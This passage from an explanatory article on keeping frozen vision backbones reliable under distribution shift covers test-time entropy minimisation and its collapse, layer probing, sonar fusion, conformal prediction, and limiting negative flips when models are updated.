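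Adding a small component on top of a frozen backbone may also be less effective than changing the backbone itself. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) compares two ways of training the same correction. A projection head on fixed embeddings improved on the original model, but fine-tuning the backbone with a small set of added weights did better, both at the hospitals used for adaptation and at other hospitals.

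### Adapting while the app is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the unlabelled images it meets in use. The standard method relies on entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

An app that gives glass a 60% probability and other rubbish 40% has an entropy of 0.67. At 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Entropy minimisation repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of new photographs through the model and compute the probabilities.
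2. Average the entropy over the batch.
3. Change a few parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average.
4. Answer with the changed model and go on to the next batch.

Tent, the best-known test-time adaptation method, changes only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers. Those layers are inside the backbone, so a team that receives only embeddings has to adapt its own head instead.

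To see what a step does, take an app that only decides whether an object is glass. If s is the log-odds of glass and p the probability, the slope of the entropy is

dH/ds = −s p (1 − p).

Lowering the entropy therefore raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, so each photograph pushes the model towards the answer it already gives. Answers change only because the photographs share parameters, so the combined push from many photographs can outweigh the push from a few. If bottles and other rubbish form two well-separated groups and the decision boundary lies near the edge of one group, these pushes tend to move the boundary into the gap between the groups, where it should be.

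Minimising entropy can also ruin the model. In kitchens, the head that learned to rely on the depot's lighting gives bottles average log-odds of glass of −0.2 and other rubbish −4.2, with a standard deviation of 2 for each. If the developers let it adapt only the constant b that it adds to every score, every step lowers b on average, because both averages are negative. The head recognises 46% of kitchen bottles at first, 27% once b has fallen by 1, and 14% once it has fallen by 2. Eventually it answers "not glass" to everything, and the entropy is almost zero, which counts as success under the adaptation's objective.

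This is called collapse. It is most likely when the model starts with many errors, when batches are small or contain mostly one class, and when adaptation runs for a long time without a reset. Common safeguards are to skip the most uncertain photographs, to return regularly to the original parameters, and to reward variety by minimising

average of H(p) − H(p̄),

where p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. The reward for variety has its own risk. If residents photograph only bottles on the day after a party, it will push some of the bottles into other bins. Since falling entropy can't reveal a collapse, the developers should watch how often the app gives each answer.

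Standardising the features, as Lee and colleagues did, also needs only unlabelled images. It doesn't rely on the model's own predictions, so mistakes can't reinforce themselves this way. It can still overcorrect when the mix of classes changes.

### Reading an earlier layer

A team that has the backbone's weights can attach its head somewhere other than the final output, even if it lacks the resources to retrain them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* tested this for 15 vision backbones on 18 image collections. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network that expands every vector, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it again. The expanded vectors, called activations, were the best place to attach a linear head in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of backbone and collection. The ordinary output of a layer, at any depth, was best in only 5.9%.

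The table shows the accuracy of two backbones with 307 million parameters using their ordinary final output, and the change in percentage points when using activations from the last layer or from the best of all locations instead.

| Images | DINOv2: final output | Last activations | Best location | DINOv3: final output | Last activations | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 91.7 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 93.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
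| Motion blur | 87.4 | +0.7 | +1.9 | 87.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sketches | 73.9 | +2.8 | +2.8 | 77.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 70.1 | +2.1 | +3.0 | 67.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Quick drawings | 59.6 | +3.5 | +8.4 | 61.0 | +2.3 | +7.0 |
| Average of all 18 | 78.0 | +1.3 | +2.4 | 79.8 | +0.4 | +1.7 |

The gain from the best location was larger on image collections where the backbones had a higher average error, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In a separate test, heads trained on clean small photographs were tested on corrupted ones. The gain grew as the corruption got worse, and the best location moved to earlier layers. This may be because the last layers specialise in the kinds of image used for pretraining. Fine-tuning a backbone on the new images made its last layers the best location again.

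These gains are hard to achieve in full. The study picked the best location by its accuracy on the test images, so the last column for each backbone is an upper limit. A developer would have to choose the location using separate labelled images from the new conditions. Using the last layer's activations requires no search, and they beat the final output in 63.7% of all combinations, but on average they achieved less than half of the possible gain. These activations are also longer vectors than the final output, so the head has more weights to learn. The possible gain was also smaller for backbones with more pretraining. The best location removed 15.7% of the errors for the oldest family of models and 7.6% for DINOv3.

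### Adding another model or sensor

A second backbone often shares the first one's errors, so an additional sensor has a better chance of correcting them. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) combines a frozen DINOv2 with sonar, which doesn't need clear water. A small network, the gate, sets how much each contributes using two weights that add up to 1. Alam darkened, discoloured, clouded and blurred the camera images at five levels, from clean to extreme, and left the sonar unchanged.

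At the extreme level, DINOv2 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.461 alone and 0.615 with sonar. The sonar's weight rose from 14% on clean images to 41% on the worst. This worked because the gate was trained on all five levels. A gate trained only on clean images lost more of its accuracy, since it had no examples from which to learn when the camera was unreliable. The gain was largest for cloudy water and blur, and small for loss of colour alone.

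Alam calls the study preliminary. The images came from a test pool 7 metres long, the damage was artificial and of the same kinds in training and testing, and the system received images already cropped to the objects. Mud in a real harbour might differ from all five levels in the study.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues found a second, more unusual option for pathology, which is to use text descriptions of the tissue. Virchow2 first sorts the patches of a slide into groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general model, then describes each group, with instructions to mention cells and tissue structure but not colour or brightness. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding, and every patch receives a weighted average of these embeddings. In the test that reversed the link between hospital and tumour, this system kept almost perfect accuracy on lymph nodes. On lung cancer it lost accuracy but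 was the only system with an AUC above 0.5.

The description leaves out most of what identifies the hospital, but it can also leave out useful detail. When training and test patches came from the same hospitals, some ordinary backbones were more accurate on lung cancer than the description-based method. The two experiments used only 56 and 30 slides, and two models with public weights did worse than Gemini when used to write the descriptions.

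### Declining to answer

An app that can't correct an error can sometimes avoid it by admitting doubt. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. For a guarantee of 95%, the developers proceed as follows:

1. Collect n labelled photographs that the head has not trained on.
2. Give each a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the head gave to the correct bin.
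3. Sort the scores and take as the limit q the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, list every bin whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 photographs, q is the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7. If the app assigns a milk carton a probability of 50% for paper, 35% for plastics and less for the other two bins, the set is paper and plastics, because both have a probability of at least 30%. The app can show both or ask for another photograph.

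The guarantee needs no assumption about the head. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. So there is a 95% chance that it is among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right bin.

The argument fails under distribution shift because the new photograph is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the developers calibrate the glass detector that relies on lighting, using the original mixture of depot and kitchen photographs. For 95% coverage, the set must include every answer with a probability of at least 36%. In kitchens where half the items are glass, the set contains the right answer only 78% of the time. It does so for 58% of bottles, and the other 42% get only "not glass", with no indication of uncertainty.

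If only the inputs change, the developers can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration photographs that resemble the new ones. That wouldn't work here, because a given kitchen photograph is now more likely to show glass than it was in the training data. The developers would have to calibrate again on labelled kitchen photographs, using at least 19 for a 95% guarantee. With fewer, the position in step 3 would lie beyond the end of the list. Recalibration restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger, and it leaves the head as inaccurate as before.

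Confidence thresholds can fail even when accuracy seems stable. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a controlled study that scanned the same slides on several scanners. The models' confidence changed with the scanner, although they ranked the cases about equally well on each. A hospital that sends every case below 80% confidence to a second pathologist could therefore send different cases after buying a new scanner.

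### When a new version arrives

Replacing a backbone changes every embedding, so even a better version gets some old cases wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these cases negative flips and defined the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / N,

where N is the number of inputs tested. Suppose the town tests an update on 1,000 photographs.

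| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, because the new version corrects the old version's errors on 10% of the photographs and makes new errors on 5%. This 5% is the negative flip rate, and it accounts for a third of the new version's 150 errors. A resident who has learned that the app recognises a certain carton will notice the new errors more than the improvements.

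A model with few errors can't have many negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. Here that is 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%, so the relative rate is 5/12, or 42%.

Predictions can flip without any real change in the method. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a large ResNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5%. Repairing a backbone may also cause flips. After the repair in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on PathoROB changed by at most half a percentage point, but that average doesn't show how many patches had their predictions flipped.

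Positive-congruent training tries to keep the old model's correct answers without copying its mistakes. The most successful loss that Yan and colleagues tried for a single model, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

Σ_i [α + β · c_i] · ½ ‖s_new(x_i) − s_old(x_i)‖²,

where s_new and s_old are the two models' scores and c_i is 1 if the old model classified photograph i correctly and 0 if not. The new model therefore pays more for departing from a correct answer than from a wrong one. When they trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Simply giving more weight to the photographs that the old model got right left the rate at 5.72%.

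Ensembles did better still, with a rate of 1.70% and fewer errors, because averaging many networks cancels much of the randomness in each. But they had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. Later work tried to keep this benefit without the extra parameters. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, ELODI, which trains a single network to imitate an ensemble.

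Their own method suits common updates in which a team adds training data but keeps the same model. They fine-tune the new model from the old one's weights, then average the two sets of weights, giving the old weights a share α. WiSE-FT also averages weights, but the aim here is to preserve the old model's answers rather than robustness. On three text classification tasks, the method reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three with no loss of the new model's accuracy. In all but one of their experiments, some α above zero achieved this.

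For linear heads on an unchanged backbone, averaging the weights of the old and new heads is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose a positive score means glass, and the old head gives a glass bottle 0.4 while the new one gives it −0.1. With a weight of α = 0.3 on the old head, the averaged score is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05, so the bottle is still classified correctly. Another glass bottle, which the old head scored at −0.1 and the new one at 0.4, gets −0.03 + 0.28 = 0.25, so the averaged head keeps the new head's correction.

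Averaging weights won't help the town move from DINOv2 to DINOv3. The 17th number in one embedding is unrelated to the 17th in the other, so averaging the two heads would be meaningless. The developers could average the two apps' scores, but they would have to run both backbones. An option that takes less computation is to train the new head with focal distillation, which compares only scores and works with any pair of backbones. It is uncertain how much this would reduce flips with a frozen backbone, because Yan and colleagues trained whole networks, and a head can't restore an old answer that depended on a detail missing from the new embedding.

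### Checks before deployment and before an update

The most useful check before deployment is to test the system on labelled images from the place where people will use it. Scores on familiar data can't replace this test. Sharma and Tapadiva found that even effective robustness was uninformative for their blood-cell backbones, because the backbones' scores on familiar images were too close together to fit a meaningful line.

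Anyone using a published robustness score also needs to ask whether the backbone has already seen data from the test's source. Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a small DINOv2 backbone on labelled cells from one collection, then trained a new head on Acevedo, their usual training set. Macro-F1 on the collection the backbone had seen rose by between 0.25 and 0.32. They take this as evidence that exposure to a scanner can make a backbone look more robust than it is. But scores on collections it had not seen also rose, by between 0.06 and 0.33, so it must also have learned something about blood cells in general.

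The labelled set should include rare combinations of class and source. The developers can use half of it to choose between corrections, layers and thresholds, always including the uncorrected system as an option, and keep the other half for a final test. For pathology, Grisi and colleagues' margin can help narrow the choice of backbone first. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) offers another check, which simulates staining conditions with known, measurable properties so that a laboratory can see which property of the stain caused any fall in accuracy.

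An update calls for a direct comparison of the two versions:

- Keep the old version's weights and its answers on a fixed set of images. If the supplier runs the backbone, ask for a fixed version number and notice of changes.
- Run both versions on recent images without showing residents the new answers. Only the images on which they disagree can be negative flips, so these are the only ones that need labels for this purpose.
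- Count negative flips separately for each class and source. With 1,000 images and a rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and it is much wider for a small group.
- Retrain the head, and estimate the feature averages, confidence thresholds and conformal limit again, because all of them belong to the old embeddings.
- Decide beforehand how many negative flips are acceptable and which kinds are not, such as a tumour that the old version found and the new one calls normal.
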